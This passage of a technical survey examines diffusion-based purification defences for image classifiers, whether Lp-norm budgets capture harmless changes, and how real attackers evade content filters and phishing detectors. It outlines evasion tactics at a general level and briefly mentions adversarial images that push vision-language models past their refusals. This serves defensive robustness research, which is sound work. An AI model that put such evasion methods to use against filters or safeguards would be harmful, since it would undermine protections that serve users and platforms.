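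This rules out the idea that purification works by shrinking the distance to the original. It doesn't rule out projection, because a purified image can be natural without being the original. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification brought the attacked images, as a group, closer to the clean ones. But purifiers that produced a closer match weren't consistently more robust, so the closer match can't fully explain the robustness.

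Kassis and colleagues object to projection on other grounds. The neural network that is supposed to steer images towards natural ones produces output that depends on the attacker's input. They prove that an attack with correct gradients optimises the whole denoising process, so it pushes the purifier to produce images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem establishes the attack's objective, but not that the attack can succeed within a given budget. The evidence that it can is the measured fall in robust accuracy.

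Liu and colleagues tested a purifier against an attacker who knows its random numbers in advance. They used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and a smaller diffusion model than DiffPure's.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Most of the robustness disappeared when the attacker knew all the noise. A second purifier, whose denoising is deterministic, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added at the start. The purifiers were therefore removing few of the perturbations. The most damaging direction is different for every draw of the noise, so an attacker who didn't know the noise couldn't find it.

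Even a white-box attacker would not normally know this noise, so the protection could be real. Liu and colleagues support this with an attack on 128 known noise draws at once, which raised the classifier's loss much less than an attack on a single draw. This suggests that no single perturbation works well against all 128 draws.

Yuezhang and Wei take a less favourable view and call the effect gradient masking, meaning that the attack fails because its gradients are poor. They compared ordinary attacks with the best attack for a particular noise draw. Attacks built for two different draws correlated at only 0.08, and averaging the gradients over many draws raised the correlation with the best attack to just 0.17. The robustness due to randomness shrank as this correlation grew. However, none of the ordinary attacks had a correlation much above 0.2, so there is no evidence on how better-aimed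 attacks would perform.

Yuezhang and Wei also found that, with the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of perturbed images from an L2 radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. Purifying the same image repeatedly with new noise spread the results out to a radius of 3.28. For a given noise sample, the purifier therefore keeps nearby images close together, and where they end up depends mainly on the noise.

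The compression rate is the distance between a perturbed image and its original after both are purified with the same fixed noise, divided by the size of the perturbation. The table shows how this rate relates to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker also faces that fixed noise.

| Forward steps | Average compression rate | Robust accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
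| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At a compression rate of 0.231, the purifier shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a perturbation the unprotected classifier could withstand around each purified image. From this they predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0% at 100 steps, close to the measured 23.7%. For a deterministic purifier, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. For one that skipped the initial noise, they predicted 40.9% but measured 34.9%. One likely reason for this overestimate is that they measured compression with random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less.

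Of the three explanations, compression has the strongest evidence, because it predicts robustness from measurements made without attacking the purifier. It is also compatible with a weaker form of projection. In Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, the diffusion model shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but mostly preserves changes from one natural image to another.

Compression explains only the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests, DiffPure-style purification had 59.3% robust accuracy with random noise, and more than half of that came from the randomness. A stronger attack would remove some of this robustness, but some would probably remain, since an attacker can't tailor an input to noise that hasn't been drawn yet. Resubmitting inputs also reduces this robustness, because each attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable draw.

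### Purifiers trained against attacks

If ordinary diffusion models remove attacks poorly, an obvious remedy is to train them on attacks. *ADBM* does this by starting from an existing diffusion model and training it for about a tenth as many steps as the original training took. Using WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the paper compares ADBM with DiffPure, with the same fast denoising method for both, and with a network trained on L∞ attacks.

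| System | Clean accuracy | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1.0 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| *ADBM* | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.25% | 70.72% | 28.98% | 8.48% |

The adversarially trained network is far better against the attacks it was trained on and far worse against the others. *ADBM* was also trained on L∞ attacks, but its improvement carries over to L1 and, to a lesser extent, L2. The main advantage of purifiers in this comparison is that they defend against a wider range of attacks.

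*ADBM* did even better when the attacker couldn't compute its gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it averaged 93.21% accuracy against four such attacks, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained network. One of the four attacks reused perturbations made for an undefended classifier. Perturbations made to beat another purifier may be much more effective. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks built on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255, when all the purifiers used the same classifier. That experiment did not include *ADBM*.

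Liu and colleagues propose a similar method, ADDT, which creates perturbations that fool a classifier after purification, then replaces their values with Gaussian ones ranked in the same order. This makes the perturbations resemble the noise that diffusion models normally train on. With WideResNet-28-10 and the stronger of their attacks, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76%. It also improved robustness when the attacker knew the noise used in purification, so the purifier did remove more of the perturbation. On ImageNet, ADDT raised robust accuracy under the same attack only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

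These gains are small compared with the effect of the evaluation rule, which changed DiffPure's result by more than 20 points. The figures for both methods come from their own designers. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists *ADBM* at 70.51% under BPDA, but that attack leaves DiffPure at 81.40% and is far too weak to rank the two methods.

### New designs in 2026

NADD (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, it pulls each early denoising step towards a random point in a ring around the submitted image. The ring is far enough from the image to avoid restoring the perturbation and close enough to preserve the object. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising. It purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for the slower of the earlier purifiers that Nguyen and colleagues timed.

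Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy for NADD on ImageNet at 4/255, which they describe as a record for both purification and adversarial training. This is 2.07 points above the best earlier result in their comparison, but well below the 62.12% that leads the RobustBench ranking at this budget. They measured it with AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, but NADD needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, so they could compute full gradients.

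Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the purified image is very likely to stay within the ring's outer edge. The proof for the inner edge is much weaker. With 38 steps, it guarantees only about a 0.5% chance that the image ends up far enough away. Neither result guarantees the label, and the ordinary smoothing certificate doesn't apply because NADD uses the submitted image again after adding noise.

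TARO changes the image gradually instead of running the usual denoising process. At each update, it adds noise to the image at two or three levels and denoises each version. Versions denoised from higher noise levels show the overall structure with less of the perturbation, while those from lower levels keep more detail. TARO combines these versions into a target and moves the image towards it.

With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two-level version had 88.27% robust accuracy against PGD with approximate gradients. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full purification path with AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 71.09%, measured on 128 images with a margin of error of about eight points. A variant that also uses a model of typical perturbations kept 87.50%, and in their tests it also withstood Kassis and colleagues' perceptual attack.

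TARO's 87.50% would be far above the 73.71% that leads RobustBench, but results for ScoreOpt, an older purifier of the same type, suggest that the attack on TARO may have missed many adversarial examples. Wesego and Rooshenas report 74.22% for ScoreOpt under their full-path attack, whereas *ADBM* reports 13.28% with a larger classifier and a 200-step PGD attack. The settings differ, but a larger classifier would not normally lower accuracy by 60 points. DiffPure's first figure, 70.64%, also came from its own designers using AutoAttack, and PGD with better gradients later reduced it by a third.

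## Is a small norm the same as a harmless change?

A norm budget is meant to limit an attacker to harmless changes, meaning those that keep an image's correct label. For a ball to express that rule exactly, every change inside it would have to be harmless, and every harmless change would have to lie inside it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, make a similar distinction and find that both conditions can fail. If a harmless change lies outside the ball, the certificate is still true but doesn't cover that change. If a harmful change lies inside, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on the changed image.

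### Harmless changes outside the ball

Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, and someone shifts the picture one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels turns from white to black, so 96 values change by 1. The L2 norm of the change is √96, or about 9.8, which is nearly 20 times the standard budget of 0.5. The L∞ norm is 1, the largest possible.

A slight change in brightness can also exceed the standard budgets. Adding 0.05 to every value makes an image only slightly lighter, but the change has an L2 norm of 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, and an L∞ norm of about 13/255. Sharif and colleagues give two CIFAR-10 examples in which small rotations and shifts of real photographs led a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.8, and the L∞ distances at least 0.87.

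Norms also don't depend on where in the image a change falls. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked people to increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it. In one test, the change altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat by the same amount. The median participant noticed it at step 62 of 128 when the values were scattered at random, but at step 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Every Lp norm assigns the same size to changes that alter the same number of values by the same amount, so no choice of p can account for this difference. The experiment measured whether people notice a change, which is a stricter test than whether they would change the label.

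### Harmful changes inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues tested the other claim by asking 399 people to label images. One group saw the originals, a second saw images from attacks aimed only at a neural network, and a third saw images that were about equally far from the originals but designed to mislead people as well. For the third group, a team member edited the MNIST digits by hand, and an algorithm made the CIFAR-10 images.

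| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Attack on the network only | Attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. A small norm doesn't guarantee that people will see the same thing. But the CIFAR-10 changes were large by current standards, at 12 times the usual L2 budget and more than three times the usual L∞ budget. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool anyone.

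Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual budget of 8/255. They trained a network that reaches 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another class. The rest had become too ambiguous to recognise.

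The first claim fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at the standard budget. This estimate is rough because it relied on only three human raters, and some of the images were hard to label even before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. Separately, they measured how robustness grows with model size and training data, and projected that it would also level off near 90%. If both estimates are right, perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible goal, because a network could reach it only by giving some attacked images their original labels even though those labels no longer fit.

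How easily an attack misleads people depends on which network it targets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs by up to 30 in L2, while two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart. Attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but attacks on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them, and longer viewing made little difference. In a harder test, where the attacks aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose that category 60% of the time. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed by using patterns that people ignore. A robust network reacts less to these patterns, so the attacker has to change the visible content. As defences improve, a growing share of successful attacks may therefore change the image's true label.

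### Robust classifiers that miss real changes

A harmful change inside the ball creates an unusual kind of adversarial example, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this an invariance-based adversarial example. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same label and so misses every real change.

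A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so this step makes the classifier very robust in L∞. But with a budget of 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.4 and fade an old one from 1 to 0.6. A person may then read a different digit, even though the classifier's first step still produces the same black-and-white image.

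Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built such examples for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their algorithm rotates, shifts and resizes training images of other digits until one lines up well with the original image, then changes the original to resemble it as closely as the budget allows. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

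| L∞ budget | Algorithm | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 images the algorithm had made at this budget, the network gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate. But its labels matched the people's on only 63% of these images and on 12% of the hand-edited ones, about the rate of random guessing. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label on images that now showed a different digit.

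Training for more robustness made this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against L∞ attacks of up to 0.4, and the networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits. All of them did worse than an undefended network. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the test set contains few borderline shapes. A network can therefore rely on crude cues, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

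### When a certificate guarantees an error

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that turns an image x into one of another class. If a system labels x correctly with a certified radius larger than ε*(x), the certified ball contains an image of another class. The certificate guarantees that the system mislabels that image, but certified accuracy still counts x as a success.

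The same reasoning limits the radii of any two images with different correct labels. If a system labels both correctly, their certified balls can't overlap, because an image in both balls would need two labels. The two radii can add up to no more than the distance between the images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) includes a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2. If both have the same certified radius, it can't exceed about 1.6. The purified system of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 82.6% of MNIST digits at 2.25, but no system could certify both of these digits with their correct labels at that budget.

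On CIFAR-10, the largest certified radii may already be too large for some images. An L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so an L2 ball of radius 2.0 around each original image contains any altered version that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. About 3% of the test images looked like a different class to most of their human raters after being altered. If a purified classifier certified one of those images at 2.0, it would be guaranteed to make an error, because it would have to give the original and altered versions the same label. This is probably rare, since images with large certified radii tend to be clear examples of their class.

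ImageNet certificates seem to leave a wider gap between the certified radius and a change that alters what people see. Published results for purifiers stop at an L2 radius of about 3. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, and Gaziv and colleagues found that their targeted attacks began to have a clear effect on people at an L2 of about 9.

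### Why the right budget differs between images

Some images need much less change than others to become a different class. One short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, but it takes more to turn a 0 into a 4. An attacker can replace a small bird in a photograph of a large sky by changing few pixels, but must change many more if the bird fills the frame. One budget for the whole dataset will therefore be too large for some images or needlessly small for others.

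The distance between images of different classes gives an upper limit on the budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The table shows the smallest distance for each dataset, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. Half that distance is the largest budget at which a classifier could be robust on both images of the closest pair.

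| Dataset | Typical L∞ budget | Closest pair | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All the typical budgets are below the limit, but the MNIST budget of 0.4 is above it. This shows, even without the human study, that 0.4 was too large for some digits. Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within r of every image. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict at the usual budgets.

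That conclusion depends on how well the dataset represents all the images people would recognise. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found attacks that changed what people saw with a perturbation of 0.031. An attacker can create images that no dataset contains, so a safe budget may be much smaller than the distance between training images suggests. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) has the same limitation because it calculates the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a particular set of images. For CIFAR-10, that minimum is zero up to an L∞ budget of about 0.2.

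Randomised smoothing gives each image its own radius, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation doesn't account for how close the nearest image of another class is. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate budget for each image, but that would need either a reliable automatic rule or a person to check every image.

A better measure of distance could in principle remove the need for separate budgets, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. One could then classify every new image correctly by storing a single example of each class and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

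### Distances based on perception or on the task

Imperfect measures could still improve on norms. An older candidate is structural similarity (SSIM), but Sharif and colleagues show that it can rate images as similar after a meaningful change and as dissimilar after a harmless one. Swapping the faces of two actors in a photograph left an SSIM of 0.95, while adding harmless noise to the original lowered it to 0.87. For the slightly transformed horse, SSIM was only 0.36.

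LPIPS, the best-known learned perceptual distance, passes two images through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses an LPIPS budget instead of a norm budget, for both attacks and adversarial training. It reports that this budget closely approximates the set of changes people can't see, and that training with it also helps against kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on.

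The drawback is that a neural network now defines which changes are allowed, and attackers can fool that network too. An attacker might find a change that is obvious to people but small in LPIPS, or a defender might wrongly rule out a change that nobody would notice. LPIPS budgets are also harder to enforce, because an attack program can only approximately project a perturbation back into an LPIPS ball, and doing so takes considerable computation.

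Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, base their measure on the classification task instead. They treat a perturbation as dangerous if it moves an image towards images of other classes. For an original x and an image x̃ of another class, the unsafe direction is

u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

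The threat of a perturbation δ, which they call its projected displacement, is

max over x̃ of max(δ·u, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂).

The numerator is how far δ moves the image in the unsafe direction, and the denominator is half the distance to x̃. A threat of 1 therefore means the perturbation has covered half the distance to some image of another class. For ImageNet, each image is compared with 50 training images from each of the other 999 classes.

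In a two-pixel example, the image is (0.3, 0.5) and the only image of another class is (0.9, 0.5), which is 0.6 away. The perturbation (0.3, 0) covers half the distance and has a threat of 1. The perturbations (0, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0) have the same L2 and L∞ norms but a threat of zero, because neither moves the image in the unsafe direction, toward (0.9, 0.5).

For a photograph of a rose hip, Muthukumar and colleagues compared four changes with the same L∞ norm of 240/255. The threat measure was 3.16 for a change to another class, 1.30 for motion blur, 0.82 for Gaussian noise and 0.38 for a change in colour saturation. The harmful change scored highest, but a limit of 1 would also have excluded the harmless blur.

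They then applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to 5,000 ImageNet images at five levels of severity. On average, a threat limit could admit most of the corruptions while excluding changes that turn an image into another class, which no L∞ limit could do. DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance trained on people's judgements, separated the two kinds of change about as well. Projected displacement needs no such training, but it needs labelled images that represent every class well.

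Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers at an L∞ budget of 16/255. Adding a limit on threat raised robust accuracy from 25% to 32% for the strongest classifier and from 4% to 17% for the one that was weakest without it. They take this as a sign that the limit removes unsafe changes, but the increase alone doesn't show that the excluded changes were harmful, because any further restriction on the attacker can only raise true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. The attack was designed for L∞ and adjusted to the threat limit afterwards, so one designed for both limits might have lowered accuracy further.

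### Can the alternatives be certified?

Muthukumar and colleagues tested their measure only with attacks and gave no certificate. The set of perturbations below a given threat is convex with flat boundaries, so it might suit exact verification of a small network. Randomised smoothing suits it badly because the set contains harmless changes with very large L2 norms, and an L2 ball that covered the set would have to be far larger than any certified ball for ImageNet.

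Projected displacement also lacks the symmetry of a norm, which lets a certificate around the received image cover the original. It depends on the original image and its class, and the defender has neither. A small threat measured from the received image therefore wouldn't show that the threat measured from the original was small.

For a distance like LPIPS, a defender could in principle add the noise to the network's activations instead of the pixels. The smoothing theorem applies to any list of numbers, so it would guarantee a radius in the distance between activations. But an ordinary diffusion purifier works on images, so it couldn't remove this noise. The guarantee would also be only as meaningful as the distance, since two visibly different images with nearly the same activations would have to get the same label.

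LipSim, a perceptual distance from 2023, provably limits how much a small perturbation can change its similarity score, because its network uses layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. This makes LipSim harder to fool, but the guarantee still relies on a norm, since it applies to perturbations within an L2 ball.

### The case for small norm budgets

Norms are easier to defend as a test than as a definition of harm. At small budgets, norm-bounded changes are harmless for most images, and a classifier that fails on them fails by any reasonable standard. If it changes its answer when no pixel has changed by more than two grey levels and the object looks the same, that would still be a mistake under a better distance measure. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call robustness to norm-bounded perturbations "a useful benchmark task".

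The second claim matters less for this purpose, because a test can expose a weakness without including every harmless change. A good result, however, is evidence only about the changes the test included. Some attacks on purifiers replace the norm limit with a perceptual one, which lets them use harmless changes that a norm-based test leaves out.

A benchmark can also keep its norm budget and drop the images for which the first claim fails. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed their 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. But attacks on a different defence would invalidate different images, so people would have to recheck the images for each new system.

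## What do real attackers do that a norm budget leaves out?

A norm budget describes an attacker who receives an image, changes it slightly and has to keep the result close to the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers work under these rules. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and found no real system whose attackers would have to follow them. Their argument has three premises:

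- Real attackers can usually choose or create the image they submit.
- They rarely need their changes to be invisible.
- They can often succeed with an ordinary image that the classifier happens to mislabel.

### Attackers on a content filter

Suppose a social media site uses a purified classifier to block banned images. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five categories by what they may submit, and the table shows how each category applies to this filter.

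| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that nobody could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone posts a private photograph of a particular person to harass them |
| Content-constrained input | Any image with the right kind of content | A troll wants to post any banned picture |
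| Non-suspicious input | Any image that looks ordinary to a person | An uploader expects a moderator to glance at the post |
| Unconstrained input | Any image at all | A prankster wants to set off false alarms |

A norm budget comes closest to the first category, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example. An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to detect, but can make a more obvious one if subtle changes fail.

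A harasser has to start from a particular photograph but can crop it, recolour it or add a border, as long as the victim is recognisable. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches make similar changes to get past copyright filters. Some film a television screen, and their viewers put up with the result because they want to see the match.

The troll has even more freedom because they can try many unrelated images. If the filter misses 2% of banned images, a troll who tries 35 has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Standard robustness tests leave this out because they give the attacker one random image at a time.

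Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence outside its budget, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 well. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network misclassified every image. Drawing a straight line across the image at random also made the network misclassify it, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because a ball big enough to contain the images with altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits.

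### Submitting an ordinary image

The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, fooled it with objects such as a traffic cone.

Many defences make this attack easier because they lower clean accuracy. BEiT on its own mislabels 11.4% of ImageNet test images. The smoothed system that Carlini and colleagues built on it fails on 17.2% at σ = 0.25, counting abstentions as failures. If failures are independent, an attacker who submits five ordinary images has a 45% chance of at least one failure against BEiT and a 61% chance against the smoothed system.

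Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with the others about how much this matters. He argues that security depends less on how many errors a classifier makes than on how easily attackers can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other classifiers. A defender should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

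(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

An undefended CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The leading network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it is more accurate overall once attackers supply about 1.5% of the inputs. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a weaker defence improved overall accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Both calculations assume that attackers keep to the norm budget. If they submit ordinary images instead, the undefended network is more accurate regardless of how many attackers there are.

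### Evidence from deployed systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no attacks that used adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

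Phishing is a useful comparison because some detectors work on images, checking whether a page looks like that of a well-known brand. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that security companies have begun to deploy them. Apruzzese and colleagues released 100 pages that had got past a company's detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces two of these, which have a strange background pattern and a blurry logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that removing the logo is enough to evade detectors that identify a brand by its logo.

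However, this evidence could miss gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, but a strong gradient attack tends to make a classifier confidently wrong. The incident database contains only what people noticed and reported. Researchers also can't verify why a logo is blurry without asking the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

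Newer studies haven't settled the question. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages, collected over ten months, that passed every security filter at five companies before recipients reported them. Evasion works in practice, but an email can pass a filter without being an adversarial example. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real gradient attack, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

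The money and labour an attack takes are the most likely explanation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

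Deployed systems also give attackers less information than a white-box test does. Facebook's spam filter had several layers, the first of which blocked mass attempts such as repeated queries. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few events reached, and the system delayed its responses. An attacker would have to get past every layer with little feedback. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial image-recognition services worked less well than suggested by research papers, which had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

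The argument that attackers prefer simple tricks because they take less effort would weaken if gradient attacks became as easy to carry out. It also concerns what attackers do today more than what a defence can withstand.

### What a norm certificate covers outside the usual attacks

A patch attack changes a small part of the image by any amount. A physical patch might be a sticker on a road sign or a printed pair of glasses. If an attacker turns n values from black to white, the L2 norm of the change is √n, so a certified radius of 3, about the largest that purifiers have reached on ImageNet, covers only about nine changed values, or three colour pixels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels takes up 5% of an ImageNet image and contains 7,500 values. If each changes by half its range, the L2 norm is about 43. An L∞ certificate at 4/255 covers a patch of any size, but only if no value changes by more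 than four grey levels, which would make the patch practically invisible.

A norm budget is also hard to apply to physical objects. A camera on a moving car photographs a sign from many distances and angles, so there is no single original image from which to measure the perturbation, and a certificate for one photograph doesn't cover the others.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that subtle stickers are the main danger to road signs. An attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works in any light. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind and accidents also remove them.

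Geometric changes move the content of an image without replacing it. Even in a smooth picture, a one-pixel shift can exceed the standard budgets. If brightness rises evenly from black to white across the 32 columns of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting the picture by one column changes most values by 1/31. The total change is just over 8/255 in L∞ and about 1.8 in L2, more than three times the standard L2 budget. An L2 or L∞ certificate covers a shift only if the resulting pixel changes are small enough.

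Purifiers may still help with changes that no certificate covers. Wesego and Rooshenas tested their purifier, TARO, on CIFAR-10 images with five common kinds of damage.

| Damage | No purifier | TARO |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.6% | 92.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 90.5% |
| Snow | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Elastic distortion | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Brightness | 93.8% | 91.3% |

The purifier helped most with noise, which diffusion models learn to remove. It helped little with elastic distortion, which bends the image, and slightly lowered accuracy on images whose brightness had been changed. Nobody chose these changes to fool the classifier, so an attacker who chose a geometric distortion for that purpose would probably do more harm.

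Attackers can also use images to attack vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. An attacker may want an image that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys fifty papers, ten of which cover attacks that use diffusion models against these systems.

A certificate for a label doesn't directly apply to free text. If another program sorted the answers into fixed categories, smoothing could certify a coarser result, such as whether the answer is a refusal. But the attacker can create the image from scratch. If the model gives a harmful answer to that image, a certificate around it guarantees only that similar images get harmful answers too.

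### Certificates for patches and transformations

Certificates for these attacks exist, but they use different proofs. Derandomised smoothing, one method for patches, counts how many votes a patch could change. For example, a system might divide a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping vertical bands four columns wide, with one band starting at each of the 32 columns and wrapping around at the edge. It classifies each band separately and takes a vote. A 5 by 5 pixel patch can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. At worst, the attacker moves all eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 16.

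If "cat" wins by 25 votes to 7, for example, a patch of this size can narrow the vote to 17 to 15 at most, so it can't change the label, wherever it is and whatever it shows. The certificate covers patch changes with an L2 norm of up to √75, or about 8.7, and has no failure probability if the classifier is deterministic. However, the classifier has to recognise the object from an eighth of the image at a time.

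Purifying the whole image first would invalidate this proof, because the patch could then affect every band. The defender would have to purify each band separately, and ordinary diffusion models aren't trained on narrow strips.

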